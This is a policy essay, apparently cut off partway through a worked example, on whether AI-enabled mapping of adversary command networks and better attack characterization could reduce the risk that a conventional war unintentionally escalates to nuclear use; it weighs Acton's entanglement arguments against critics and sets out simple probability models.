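# Could AI-enabled precision and network mapping reduce inadvertent nuclear escalation?

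## How can a conventional war turn nuclear without anyone intending it?

Inadvertent nuclear escalation occurs when conventional military operations unintentionally provoke nuclear use. The usual worry is a war between two nuclear-armed states, such as the United States and China, in which one side bombs, jams or hacks the other's radars, satellites and command posts to gain an advantage in the conventional fighting. Some of that equipment also serves nuclear forces. If it stops working, leaders may conclude that the enemy is trying to disarm them, and they may act before finding out whether that is true. Analysts have debated the likelihood of this for more than forty years. A newer question is whether artificial intelligence (AI) could reduce it. AI might help an attacker identify and avoid the parts of an adversary's network that nuclear forces depend on, and it might help the attacked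 state judge what is happening to it.

The idea comes largely from the political scientist Barry Posen. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), he warned that a major conventional war would put leaders under pressure that could lead them to decisions they had never wanted to make. He developed the argument at length in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), a study of the East-West military competition in Europe in the 1980s. In his account, pressure to escalate builds up as a by-product of ordinary conventional fighting, even if nobody blunders or wants a nuclear war.

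Escalation can also be deliberate or accidental, and RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force, defines all three kinds. In deliberate escalation, a combatant widens or intensifies the war on purpose, to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. In inadvertent escalation, a combatant intentionally does something it doesn't consider escalatory, but the enemy does. Accidental escalation starts with a mistake, such as a crew bombing the wrong target or straying across a border. States deter deliberate escalation with threats and defences, and limit accidents through training and discipline. For inadvertent escalation, the RAND study recommends finding out where the enemy's thresholds lie. This is an intelligence problem, which is why some people think AI might help.

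The line between inadvertent and accidental escalation is blurry when an attacker misidentifies a target. Suppose a planner selects a bunker as a conventional command post, the crew hits it accurately, and it turns out to have been a nuclear command post. Under RAND's scheme, this would probably be classified as an accident. Most writers on the subject count it as inadvertent escalation, as does the definition at the top, because the attacker meant to strike that bunker but did not mean to threaten nuclear forces.

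"Inadvertent" also describes only the provocation. If a nuclear strike follows, someone has usually ordered it deliberately, and much of the dispute below is about whether a sane leader would give that order.

### What nuclear command does, and why it shares equipment

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and facilities through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists five functions the Pentagon assigns to the American system: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing the forces and managing them day to day. The system must also meet the "always/never" requirement that a presidential launch order always get through, whatever the damage, and that a weapon never go off by accident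 or without presidential authority.

A government needs its nuclear weapons to always work when it orders their use. An attack on a radar or communications relay can therefore frighten it as much as an attack on a missile, because even intact missiles don't deter anyone if the order to fire can't reach them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 ground, space and airborne systems in the American network. They work roughly in sequence. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places including Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missile. Under a rule known as dual phenomenology, the warning system draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, before the president is told that an attack is under way. Orders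 go out through hardened communications satellites and other links, including aircraft that relay messages to submarines.

Much of this equipment also has conventional uses. A missile's exhaust is hot whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional, so a satellite that warns of a nuclear attack will also detect a conventional missile heading for an air base. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) point out in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* that the US government openly says its warning satellites and radars can trigger defences against conventional ballistic missiles. The hardened communications satellites also carry traffic for conventional forces. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack American satellites. Outsiders know less about the Chinese system, but China's air-defence radars help protect both nuclear and conventional forces.

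Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional forces share systems, sites or links, and that conventional weapons can reach the nuclear systems. It also includes missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, such as China's DF-26.

States seem to have mixed their nuclear and conventional forces without much deliberate choice. In Acton, Arbatov and colleagues' *Entanglement* (2017), a volume of Russian and Chinese views, the Russian authors attribute the mixing at Russian bases to economic and administrative reasons. The Chinese authors say that protecting conventional forces was not China's reason for mixing them with nuclear ones, but that China is now finding that the mixing serves this purpose and has become reluctant to undo it.

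### Acton's argument

James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the modern version of the argument in 2018. During the Cold War most of the threats to nuclear weapons came from other nuclear weapons, as Acton told Ploughshares, in *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*. That has changed, and a short brief, Acton's *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (2018), traces the change to four trends:

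- Cyberweapons, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional munitions can now reach command systems that used to be safe from anything but a nuclear attack.
- The command systems themselves have become easier to hurt. Digital equipment gives hackers a way in, and the United States has cut back on spare capacity to save money.
- The United States relies more and more on dual-use nodes, meaning single elements of a network that serve nuclear and conventional operations at once. Russia and China almost certainly have some.
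- Chinese, Russian and American plans for conventional war all seem to put growing weight on attacking the enemy's command systems.

The trends also reinforce one another. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, gives the example of conventional boost-glide weapons, which fly long distances through the upper atmosphere at very high speed. Ground radars would largely miss them, so early-warning satellites would probably be the best available way to detect their launch. If the United States deploys such weapons, Russian satellites that may until now have had a purely nuclear role become dual-use without being modified, and American commanders gain a reason to destroy them.

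Acton worries about the "incidental attack," in which one side strikes a dual-use node to weaken the enemy's conventional operations and, in the process, weakens the enemy's nuclear command. He describes three ways this could lead to nuclear use.

One way is crisis instability, a fear dating from the Cold War, in which a state comes to believe that it may lose its nuclear forces unless it uses them or at least threatens to. Acton thinks this is the most likely route when the United States is the attacker, because Chinese and Russian leaders already worry about an American disarming strike. In a war over Taiwan, for example, American aircraft might destroy the centres that direct China's conventional missiles. If the same centres or cables also served nuclear missiles, Chinese leaders would see their nuclear command failing and could not be sure that the missiles themselves would not be struck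 next. *Why the Pentagon Must Think Harder about Inadvertent Escalation* (Panda and Acton, 2020) quotes the Pentagon's 2019 report on China, which acknowledged that attacks of this kind could "generate nuclear use-or-lose pressures". It is uncertain, at least publicly, how far China's conventional and nuclear command systems overlap. The danger would grow if China adopted a plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, because such a plan depends on sensors that a conventional campaign might hit.

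In the route Acton calls misinterpreted warning, the attacked state mistakes strikes on its warning sensors for preparations for a nuclear attack. Suppose Russia is firing conventional missiles at targets in Europe, and American defences keep shooting them down. Russia then attacks the American early-warning system to blind those defences. The same system would also help defend the United States against a limited nuclear strike, so officials in Washington may conclude that such a strike is coming.

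The remaining route, the damage-limitation window, does not require leaders to misjudge what the enemy is planning. American strategy aims to limit the damage the country would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy nuclear weapons before launch and intercepting some of the rest. This requires very good intelligence, especially to find mobile missiles. If China began to degrade American satellites in a conventional war, American leaders might fear losing the ability to limit damage if the war later turned nuclear, even if they believed China had no plans to use nuclear weapons. They would then have a reason to act while they still could.

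US leaders might be reluctant to lose the option of disarming China or Russia, even if it would not work. In a preface added later to the full article, *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), Acton says that such operations would almost certainly fail. But the United States does plan for them, and political leaders in the middle of a war might not grasp how poor the odds were.

Acton expects these routes to lead first to responses milder than nuclear use, such as nuclear threats or conventional strikes on anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or Russia. Those responses could still escalate the war, particularly if the United States had been avoiding such deep strikes to keep it limited. Nuclear use is also possible, most likely in a limited form meant to frighten the other side into backing down. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States explicitly threatened to consider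 nuclear use in response to attacks on nuclear command.

AI mapping could help in the Taiwan example, where the American planner may not know what else a command centre is for and could change the target list after finding out. In the European example, the Russian commander already knows about the nuclear connection, because the United States has said publicly what its warning satellites do. Russia would be striking them for a sound conventional reason, and a better map of the network would add nothing to what its commanders know. It could help if Russia better understood how Washington would react, or if Washington interpreted the attack more accurately.

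### Is "use it or lose it" bad reasoning?

In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa argue that the whole theory rests on a confusion. They say its proponents write of "pressures" and "spirals" without ever explaining why a leader in this position would choose to start a nuclear war. When Kroenig and Massa look for the reason, they nearly always find "use it or lose it," to which they have three objections.

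A leader who fears a disarming strike does not have to choose between using nuclear weapons and losing them. The leader can also negotiate, surrender, hit back with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea, disperse mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or make nuclear threats. Firing first is about the worst option, because the United States can absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate, so the state would invite the attack it feared. The idea also conflicts with ordinary deterrence theory. If a secure ability to retaliate deters nuclear attack, it should deter this attack too. Kroenig and Massa suggest that entanglement may help to keep the peace, because dual-use systems increase the number of targets that a disarming strike would have to hit.

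As a rough comparison, suppose a leader believes that the chance of a disarming attack is *p* if the state holds its fire, and that the chance of nuclear first use bringing nuclear retaliation is *q*. Assume, generously to the theory, that firing first entirely removes the danger of a disarming attack and that retaliation would be no worse than losing the arsenal. Then firing first makes sense only if *p* is larger than *q*. With invented numbers, a leader who puts *p* at 30 percent should wait if they put *q* at 80 percent, but might fire first if they believe one small demonstration shot would bring retaliation only 20 percent of the time.

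So the argument is largely about limited strikes. Kroenig and Massa respond that a limited strike works mostly by threatening more strikes. A state about to lose its arsenal has little left to threaten with, and retaliation might destroy what remains. A state with a survivable arsenal, such as Russia, can make that threat credibly, but it has no need to use its weapons before losing them.

This is a clever bind, but it assumes that leaders correctly judge how safe their own arsenals are. I think this weak point deserves more attention.

 

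Acton notes in *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War* that states tend to be pessimistic about whether their own nuclear forces would survive, and that war could make this pessimism intense. Russian contributors to the Carnegie volume doubt that an American conventional strike could disarm their country, but they say its leaders have an enduring fear of one. Such a government has an arsenal survivable enough to make limited nuclear threats credible, and may still be frightened enough to carry one out.

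The other reply is that the alternatives Kroenig and Massa list can themselves make a crisis worse. They present dispersing missiles, alerting bombers and issuing nuclear threats as sensible things to do instead of firing. Acton's work treats the same measures as escalatory, because the other side may take them for preparations to fire. Acton and colleagues add that if Russia lost its early-warning satellites, it might begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles so that it could fire at very short notice. None of these steps requires anyone to prefer nuclear war to the alternatives. Kroenig and Massa accept part of this, calling it plausible that alerts, or handing launch authority to lower commanders, could raise the risk of a nuclear accident, and they say the matter may deserve further study.

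Kroenig and Massa's critique applies more strongly to crisis instability than to Acton's other routes. Misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window concern an American government whose arsenal is fairly safe, but which might escalate for other reasons. Kroenig and Massa would presumably answer that no responsible president would fire first on such grounds. That seems right for a large strike, but less obvious for the threats and deep conventional strikes that Acton expects to come earlier.

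Past cases don't show how likely inadvertent nuclear escalation is. Kroenig and Massa find no case in which dual-capable systems led to nuclear escalation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) likewise observed in a 2024 commentary that truly inadvertent wars are rare, but this says little about how wars grow once they have begun. Acton responds to a similar point, that American cruise missiles were fired near Russia without trouble, by noting that the United States was not at war with Russia at the time. Acton also admits that there is almost no evidence for either side. The risk is credible enough for the Pentagon to have acknowledged it, but nobody can put a defensible number on it, so nobody can say how much nuclear danger better network mapping would remove.

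### What "AI" means here

Existing nuclear warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, as Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, had already asked whether AI would make inadvertent escalation more likely. The proposals in this debate mostly involve three techniques, and do not require a machine that decides whether to launch. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples, such as radar sites that analysts have marked "nuclear" or "conventional", and then estimates how likely a new site is to belong to either group. It tends to do badly when the new sites differ from the examples. Data fusion combines satellite images, radio intercepts, radar tracks and other readings into a single estimate. This can reveal a connection that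 no one sensor would show, provided that the readings do not all share the same error. Language models, which learn patterns from enormous quantities of text, can condense thousands of intelligence reports into a page for an analyst, but they can also leave out an expression of doubt on which the original judgement depended.

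## What is the case that AI could lower this risk?

People who think AI could help often conflate three arguments, any one of which could hold even if the other two fail. An attacker with a good map of the enemy's network could avoid hitting the parts that nuclear forces depend on. An attacked state with better warning could see that incoming missiles are conventional. Planners with a good model of the enemy's leaders could learn beforehand which attacks those leaders would not tolerate.

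### Leaving nuclear command alone

Nobody seems to have published the full mapping argument for nuclear command, so this section reconstructs it from work on related problems. RAND's *Denial Without Disaster*, part of a series on keeping a war over Taiwan below the nuclear threshold, argues that because China could now retaliate even after a US nuclear first strike, the United States has to consider how to tailor its conventional operations to avoid triggering Chinese nuclear first use. Planners can't do that for a command post or a cable without knowing what it is used for.

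A function map would estimate how likely each node is to serve nuclear forces. Analysts would collect evidence about each node, such as where it is, what it connects to and whether its traffic rises during missile exercises. Software would combine the evidence into a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that nuclear forces depend on a particular relay. Planners would then compare the map with their target list. They could drop a flagged node, jam it for an hour instead of destroying it, attack a different node that does the same conventional job, or pass the decision to someone more senior. If the map is accurate and planners act on it, the campaign damages less of the enemy's nuclear command for roughly the same military gain.

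AI could help mainly because mapping nuclear-command networks is such a large task. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear-command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Even the most comprehensive descriptions leave out a huge number of other networks and sensors that feed, or could feed, into those systems. A good deal is public about the American network, but outsiders mapping China's would have to compare far more fragments of information than a team of analysts could get through by hand.

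The closest existing practice is the protection of civilians. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes software that combines several sources to judge whether civilians are in or next to a building proposed as a target. Engineers at Palantir, a contractor on the Pentagon's Maven AI system, have demonstrated it. A function map would be used at the same point, between the target list and the strike. But drone operators can often see people entering a building, and investigators can sometimes establish afterwards who was inside. A relay's nuclear role may not be visible at all, and the attacker may never find out whether the map was right. So even very good results with civilians would be weak evidence that the method works for nuclear command.

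Even an incomplete map can reduce the risk by showing planners nodes to spare, unless it also makes them bolder. For example, a planner who used to avoid every doubtful bunker might start hitting the ones the map doesn't flag.

### Telling a conventional attack from a nuclear one

More people have argued for better attack characterization, which means judging an attack's type, size, origin, targets and likely purpose. If leaders had just lost a warning radar, software that combined satellite, radar and damage reports quickly enough might show them that the other incoming missiles were heading for air bases. They would then have less reason to assume the worst.

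*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) makes the general argument that AI could reduce nuclear risk through better early warning and detection, if governments implement it properly. *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022), a study from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear-weapons laboratory, suggests more specifically that new technologies, including AI, might reduce confusion about the scale and intended target of an incoming strike, and so reduce the pressure to launch on warning. The study is about how a leader decides to answer a limited nuclear attack, so this argument applies to conventional war only by analogy. It adds that an adversary could use the same technologies to hide the scope and target of its attack.

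Sankaran's earlier proposal, *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (2019), addresses false alarms. He expected AI to add perhaps only small improvements to the speed and quality of American warning. He suggested instead using an algorithm trained on past false alerts to produce arguments that the current alert is also false. This could be valuable when nothing has happened. After an incidental attack, however, the radar really is gone and leaders need to know why, and training on past false alarms would help little with that.

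Johnson comes closest to making this argument, although he thinks AI makes inadvertent escalation more likely overall. He suggests that AI-assisted warning could help Beijing tell nuclear from conventional weapons in an incoming attack. He expects the benefit to be greatest for countries without the advanced satellites and forward radars that the United States and Russia have. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that AI could speed up the sorting of conflicting signals, but could also make false indications of attack more likely under some circumstances.

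Identifying the warheads correctly would only partly reassure leaders. If they know that an attack is conventional, they may still fear that it will disarm them, because conventional weapons can destroy a nuclear command post.

### Predicting what the adversary will not tolerate

The remaining argument is that AI could help predict how an adversary's leaders would react. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) suggest software that compares the two sides' doctrines and standard procedures. It would flag routine acts, such as missile tests, exercises or reconnaissance flights, that might cross the other side's red lines during a crisis. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, goes further and wants the Pentagon to model Chinese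 decision-making closely enough to estimate the likelihood of each response to a planned strike.

Leo Keay proposes a more modest use of AI in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, a British defence institute. Keay gives language models a body of doctrine, historical cases and wargaming insights, makes them explicitly weigh escalation against restraint, and repeats the exercise hundreds of times under varying conditions. The aim is to map the ways a war could escalate, and Keay says outright that this is not prediction. In these simulations, nuclear first use tended to come when a side was about to lose the war in the theatre, well short of national collapse, and it usually stayed limited.

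Keay's tabletop exercises with human players supported the same conclusion. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the models had been exposed to wargaming insights. If the conclusion is right, it mostly concerns deliberate escalation. A government that uses nuclear weapons because it is losing may do so even if the enemy has taken care not to hit its nuclear command.

There is also a general reason to doubt such forecasts. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, argue in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that predictive systems might do very well where physical laws govern the outcome, as with a missile's point of impact, but may fail when they have to infer intentions from behaviour. Zatsepina (2026) adds, in the case of Russia, that nuclear powers understand deterrence differently. A model of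 Moscow built on American ideas of deterrence could give wrong predictions with high confidence. These problems weaken the modest version of the argument less than the ambitious one, because a planner can use a list of acts that might alarm the enemy without believing any percentage attached to them.

### What CNA told the State Department

The CNA study is the most systematic attempt to list the ways AI could raise or lower nuclear risk, but its research predates ChatGPT. The team did the work between October 2021 and February 2022 and described the AI of the time as narrow and brittle.

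The study began with a review of literature in English, Russian and Mandarin, and a matrix of how the United States, Russia and China were using AI in eight nuclear operations, from targeting and early warning to communications and damage assessment. For each use, the matrix recorded how far the country had got (exploring, pursuing, implemented and so on) and how likely the team thought that judgement was to be correct. The team then sketched the nuclear forces each country might have in about 2035, using high-end estimates, and added a list of AI uses, leaving out those it thought infeasible. Finally, two groups of experts each spent a day using these notional forces and a loose conflict scenario to look for ways the three countries' systems could interact. The workshops were meant to produce hypotheses, and nobody tested a system or estimated a probability of war.

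McDonnell and colleagues named four areas in which AI could reduce risk:

- the safety and security of the weapons themselves;
- the ability of nuclear forces and their command to survive an attack and keep working;
- more time for leaders to decide, which includes better warning and attack assessment;
- de-escalation, which includes the red-line software.

They called the effect uncertain in five others: the operation and maintenance of nuclear forces, the performance of nuclear forces, the performance of non-nuclear forces, analysis and planning, and air and missile defence. They reached no conclusion about the net effect.

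Neither list includes a function map for conventional strikes. It would probably belong under non-nuclear forces, where the study mentions targeting and planning. That is a problem for the optimistic case, because CNA classed that area as "uncertain" but both mechanisms it describes there are dangerous. In the first, AI-enabled conventional, cyber and disinformation attacks together threaten a state's existence, and its leaders turn to nuclear weapons. In the second, conventional missiles become good enough at finding mobile nuclear launchers to destroy them, which used to take a nuclear barrage.

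### Better conventional weapons could cancel the gain

Johnson had already warned of this danger in 2021. He expects AI to aggravate the three causes of inadvertent escalation that Posen identified, which are the security dilemma (in which the steps a state takes to protect itself look threatening to others), the confusion of war, and offensive military doctrine. Sensors and weapons that can track mobile missiles look like preparations for a disarming strike, whatever their owner intends. Faster fighting and a flood of unreliable information leave leaders with less time and a weaker basis for judgement. AI also gives forces that already prefer to strike early better tools for doing so.

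Johnson says the risk of inadvertent escalation depends less on whether AI-enabled strikes could really limit the damage of a nuclear war than on whether the adversary thinks they could. He reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often relying on outdated or inaccurate projections. The United States could therefore frighten China with systems that don't work particularly well.

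Later work mostly supports him on this. A SIPRI study argues that AI in purely conventional roles may amplify the existing risks of entanglement, especially if both sides come to believe it makes attacks more effective. It adds that large and varied arsenals will probably stay fairly secure in the near term, while smaller ones may not. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a recent collection of essays, warns that plentiful sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional weapons may together endanger mobile nuclear forces. Lin imagines an AI with authority to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, the AI adds to the nuclear danger even though it has no role in nuclear command.

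Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks better AI may make systems safer in some cases and breed overconfidence in others. He expects states that trust their ability to retaliate to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that entangled, complex networks raise the potential for inadvertent escalation, but that highly centralised nodes can create incentives for deliberate escalation. A network map that makes an accidental strike less likely may therefore also show which hub is most worth attacking on purpose.

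Johnson doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects, and his case only partly answers the mapping argument. He compares a war fought with AI-enhanced weapons to one fought without them. Militaries are acquiring these weapons anyway, so the stronger form of the mapping argument is that having them with a function map is safer than having them without one. Much of Johnson's case doesn't bear on that comparison. The map itself could still cause fear, because software has to locate nuclear command in order to avoid it, and the same information could be used to attack it.

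### Three chances multiplied together

The claim is easier to examine as a product:

chance of inadvertent nuclear use = *h* × *r* × *n*

Here *h* is the chance that a conventional campaign hits at least one nuclear-serving node. If it does, *r* is the chance that the attacked state's leaders read the hit as a nuclear threat, either a coming nuclear attack or an attempt to disarm them. If they do, *n* is the chance that they respond with nuclear weapons.

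Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target list contains 20 doubtful nodes, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of serving nuclear forces without the planner knowing. The chance of hitting at least one that does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If *r* is 20 percent and *n* is 10 percent, multiplying all three gives about 1.8 percent. If a function map halved the risk at every node to 5 percent, the chance of at least one such hit would fall only to 64 percent, and the product to about 1.3 percent. Halving the risk at each node would therefore cut the overall risk by little more than a quarter. That gain would disappear if fear of the attacker's new AI systems pushed *r* from 20 to 27 percent.

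The example slightly understates the map's benefit because it treats one hit as just as frightening as five. If leaders grow more alarmed with each node they lose, a map that reduces the number of hits also lowers *r*.

The table sets the three arguments against Acton's three routes to nuclear use.

| Argument | Factor it lowers | Crisis instability | Misinterpreted warning | Damage-limitation window |
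|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function map | *h* | Yes, where the attacker didn't know a node's nuclear role | Hardly, since the attacker already knows it | No |
| Better attack characterization | *r* | Partly: conventional weapons can also disarm | Yes | No |
| Model of the adversary | Mainly *h*, if planners drop the attack | Yes, if the model is right | Yes, if the model is right | No: it may warn the attacker, but the motive remains |

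None of the three does much about *n*, but another of CNA's ideas might. If AI tools could reconnect a damaged command network through spare military, commercial or allied systems, leaders who had lost several relays could still give orders and would have less reason to hurry. The attacked state could do this itself, without relying on the enemy's restraint.

AI can't address the damage-limitation window either, but for a different reason: nobody involved has made a mistake that better information would correct. The formula barely fits this case, since American leaders don't have to read the attack as a nuclear threat for the risk to arise. Better characterization of the attack would only confirm that they had lost their satellites. Chinese planners might use a model of Washington to predict the American reaction, but they would then have to choose between running the risk and sparing satellites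 that help the United States fight the conventional war.

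## Can AI work out which parts of an adversary's network serve nuclear forces?

A function map reduces the risk only if it is right about nodes whose nuclear role the attacker didn't already know. Military AI can find and name many objects in satellite pictures. Working out an object's purpose is harder, and nobody seems to have published a test of software that does this for nuclear command. The evidence therefore has to come from related problems, including two episodes in 2026 in which the US military was badly wrong about a building and a ship.

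### How analysts would build the map

AI would work from ordinary intelligence. Satellite pictures show buildings, antennas, fences and vehicles. Radio intercepts show which transmitters are active, when, and which others they communicate with, even when nobody can decrypt the messages. Public documents, such as construction tenders, company registers and engineering papers, sometimes reveal who paid for a building or which unit occupies it.

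Analysts then have to decide which records describe the same thing. A picture gives a building's position to within a few metres, but an intercept may place a transmitter only somewhere on the same hillside, and a tender may name a unit without giving an address. Computer scientists call this matching task entity resolution. Software for it compares positions, dates and names to estimate the probability that two records match. If the software attaches a missile brigade's radio traffic to the wrong hilltop, the map will mark that hilltop as a nuclear site and miss the real one.

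The matched objects become the points of a graph, and the cables, radio links and chains of command between them become its lines. Analysts can then test what would happen if a point were removed. If every known route from the national command post to a missile brigade passes through one relay, that relay serves nuclear forces, whatever it looks like in overhead images. Losing it would matter much less if there were six other routes. A computer can do this calculation quickly, but the result depends on how accurate and complete the lines are. If analysts have missed a cable, a relay the network could do without can look essential, and the stations along the cable can appear to have no nuclear role.

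Finally, the AI must estimate the probability that each node serves nuclear forces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of all nodes do, so the odds for any one relay start at 1 to 19. One relay's traffic rises whenever missile units hold exercises, which happens at 60 percent of nuclear-serving nodes and 10 percent of ordinary ones. This pattern is six times as common among nuclear-serving nodes, so the odds become 6 to 19, a probability of 24 percent. A cable also connects the relay to a missile base, as it does for 50 percent of nuclear-serving nodes and 5 percent of ordinary ones. That multiplies the odds by ten, to 60 to 19, a probability of 76 percent.

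But the last step is valid only if the two clues are independent of each other within each group. Any relay with a cable to the base might get busier during exercises, even one that carries only the base's telephone calls. In that case, the traffic adds nothing to what the cable already showed, and the correct odds are 10 to 19, or about 34 percent. Real evidence often overlaps in this way. If a map's probabilities are calculated as though every clue were independent, they will be too extreme, and planners will have no easy way to notice.

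### What military AI can do

The Pentagon's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, already does much of the work of collecting and combining data. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a single program that combines satellite imagery, radar, human intelligence and other feeds, suggests possible targets and helps staff rank them. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for it.

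Maven played a large part in the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, it helped to identify the top-priority targets and choose the weapons. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). These totals show how fast a military with such software can work through a target list, but not how many of the targets had been correctly identified.

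Public accuracy figures are scarce and old. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are probably a poor guide to the system the United States used against Iran. The steep drop in poor conditions is more relevant, because a function map would have to work during a war, despite smoke, jamming and damaged sensors.

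The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* describes the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Air Target Agent System, which is meant to draw conclusions about objects as well as recognise them. If a user asks for an analysis of a port, a language model splits the request into finding the ships, classifying them, studying the docks and forecasting traffic, and hands each part to a specialised tool. The system can also combine satellite data with reports from drones, security cameras and people on the ground. The researchers report that it cut the analysis time in a port test from 342 seconds to 198, and that the share of tasks it completed successfully rose from 70 to 90 percent.

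Similar software could do much of the work of building a function map. But a conclusion about a relay's nuclear role can't be checked the way a port analysis can, by counting the ships in the picture or waiting a day to see whether the traffic forecast was right.

The civilian-protection software described earlier also has an easier job. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Palantir's tool searches within a chosen distance of a proposed target, using data sets that the operator selects. One of them is always the No Strike List, a worldwide list of certain civilian facilities. The list can be out of date, so Palantir wants to add phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers. No equivalent list exists for nuclear command, so the function map would have to produce one.

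David Deptula, a retired general who led the early air operations in Afghanistan, likes these tools but doubts their use in a war with China, where he would expect thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. His example of a high-value target in such a war is the commander of China's strategic rocket forces, deep in a hardened command centre where "collateral damage is not an issue." That is probably right about civilians, but the bunker is about the worst place to bomb if the aim is to avoid inadvertent escalation, and a search for nearby schools and hospitals wouldn't reveal that risk. Planners wouldn't need AI to discover the bunker's nuclear connection, but they would need a rule requiring them to consider it.

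Deptula's example also points to a gap in the AI tools militaries have been building. Albergotti reports that AI currently helps mostly with unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed ones analysts have already listed. Many command posts, radars and cable junctions are fixed. A military may have known where one is for twenty years and still not know everything that depends on it.

### Why function is harder to infer than identity

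A satellite picture can show that an object is a dish antenna, how wide it is and which part of the sky it faces, but not whether the messages passing through it are orders to a nuclear missile brigade or requests for diesel. Encryption hides the content, and at a dual-use node both kinds of message may pass through the same dish. Unusual guards, extra concrete or a burst of traffic during a missile exercise sometimes suggest a nuclear role, but an important conventional headquarters might have all of these too.

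A node's function also depends on the rest of the network. A reserve relay may sit silent for years because its only job is to take over when the main ones fail. In a war, commanders leave their peacetime headquarters, switch on mobile equipment and send messages by new routes. The attacker's strikes speed up these changes. If bombing destroys two of the three relays that serve a missile brigade, the third becomes the only way to reach the brigade, which could have done without that relay a week earlier. Using a function map to choose targets can therefore make the map out of date.

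Confirmed examples are also scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin points out that machine learning is essentially statistics. Bad data produce bad outputs, and people can recognise a bad output only if they can check it against something already known to be true. A team working on ship recognition can label thousands of photographs in a few weeks, but there might be only a few dozen confirmed examples for an adversary's nuclear command, and the adversary has strong reasons to keep that number low.

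Testing the map on only a few known nodes is much less informative than it looks. Suppose analysts know of 20 confirmed nuclear-serving nodes, hold them back from training, and find that the classifier flags 18. Its measured recall is 90 percent, but with so few cases, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true recall runs from about 68 to 99 percent. If the adversary has 50 such nodes, the map could be missing anywhere from 1 to 16 of them.

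The real figure is also likely to be worse than the measured one. The confirmed nodes are the ones that were exposed, perhaps through careless radio use or a defector's report. A classifier that learns from them will be good at finding other nodes with careless operators, but nobody can measure how well it does on the rest.

There are substitutes for real examples, but each has a flaw. The United States could train software on its own network, where it knows what everything does, but the software would learn how Americans build and wire networks. It could generate artificial networks, but these would show only whether the software can solve the problem as its designers imagined it. Using analysts' existing judgements as labels would be the easiest option and probably the most misleading, because the software could agree with the analysts 95 percent of the time and share all of their mistakes.

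Lin adds that machine learning can't create new facts and only reorganises what is already in the data. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because reorganising known facts is most of what an intelligence analyst does, and a connection may well be spread across three documents that no one person has read. AI should find more of these connections as it gets better at reading and reasoning. It won't help when the deciding fact is missing from all the documents, which may be the normal case for a silent reserve relay. Deliberate deception by the adversary would make the task harder still.

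A good but imperfect map could still help planners, however. If a node has little conventional value, even a 20 percent chance that it serves nuclear forces may be reason enough to leave it alone.

### A worked example with 1,000 nodes

In a hypothetical network of 1,000 nodes, 50 serve nuclear forces. A map with 90 percent recall flags 45 of those 50. With a false-alarm rate of 4 percent, it also flags 38 of the 950 ordinary nodes.

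| | Flagged as nuclear-serving | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-serving | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Ordinary | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

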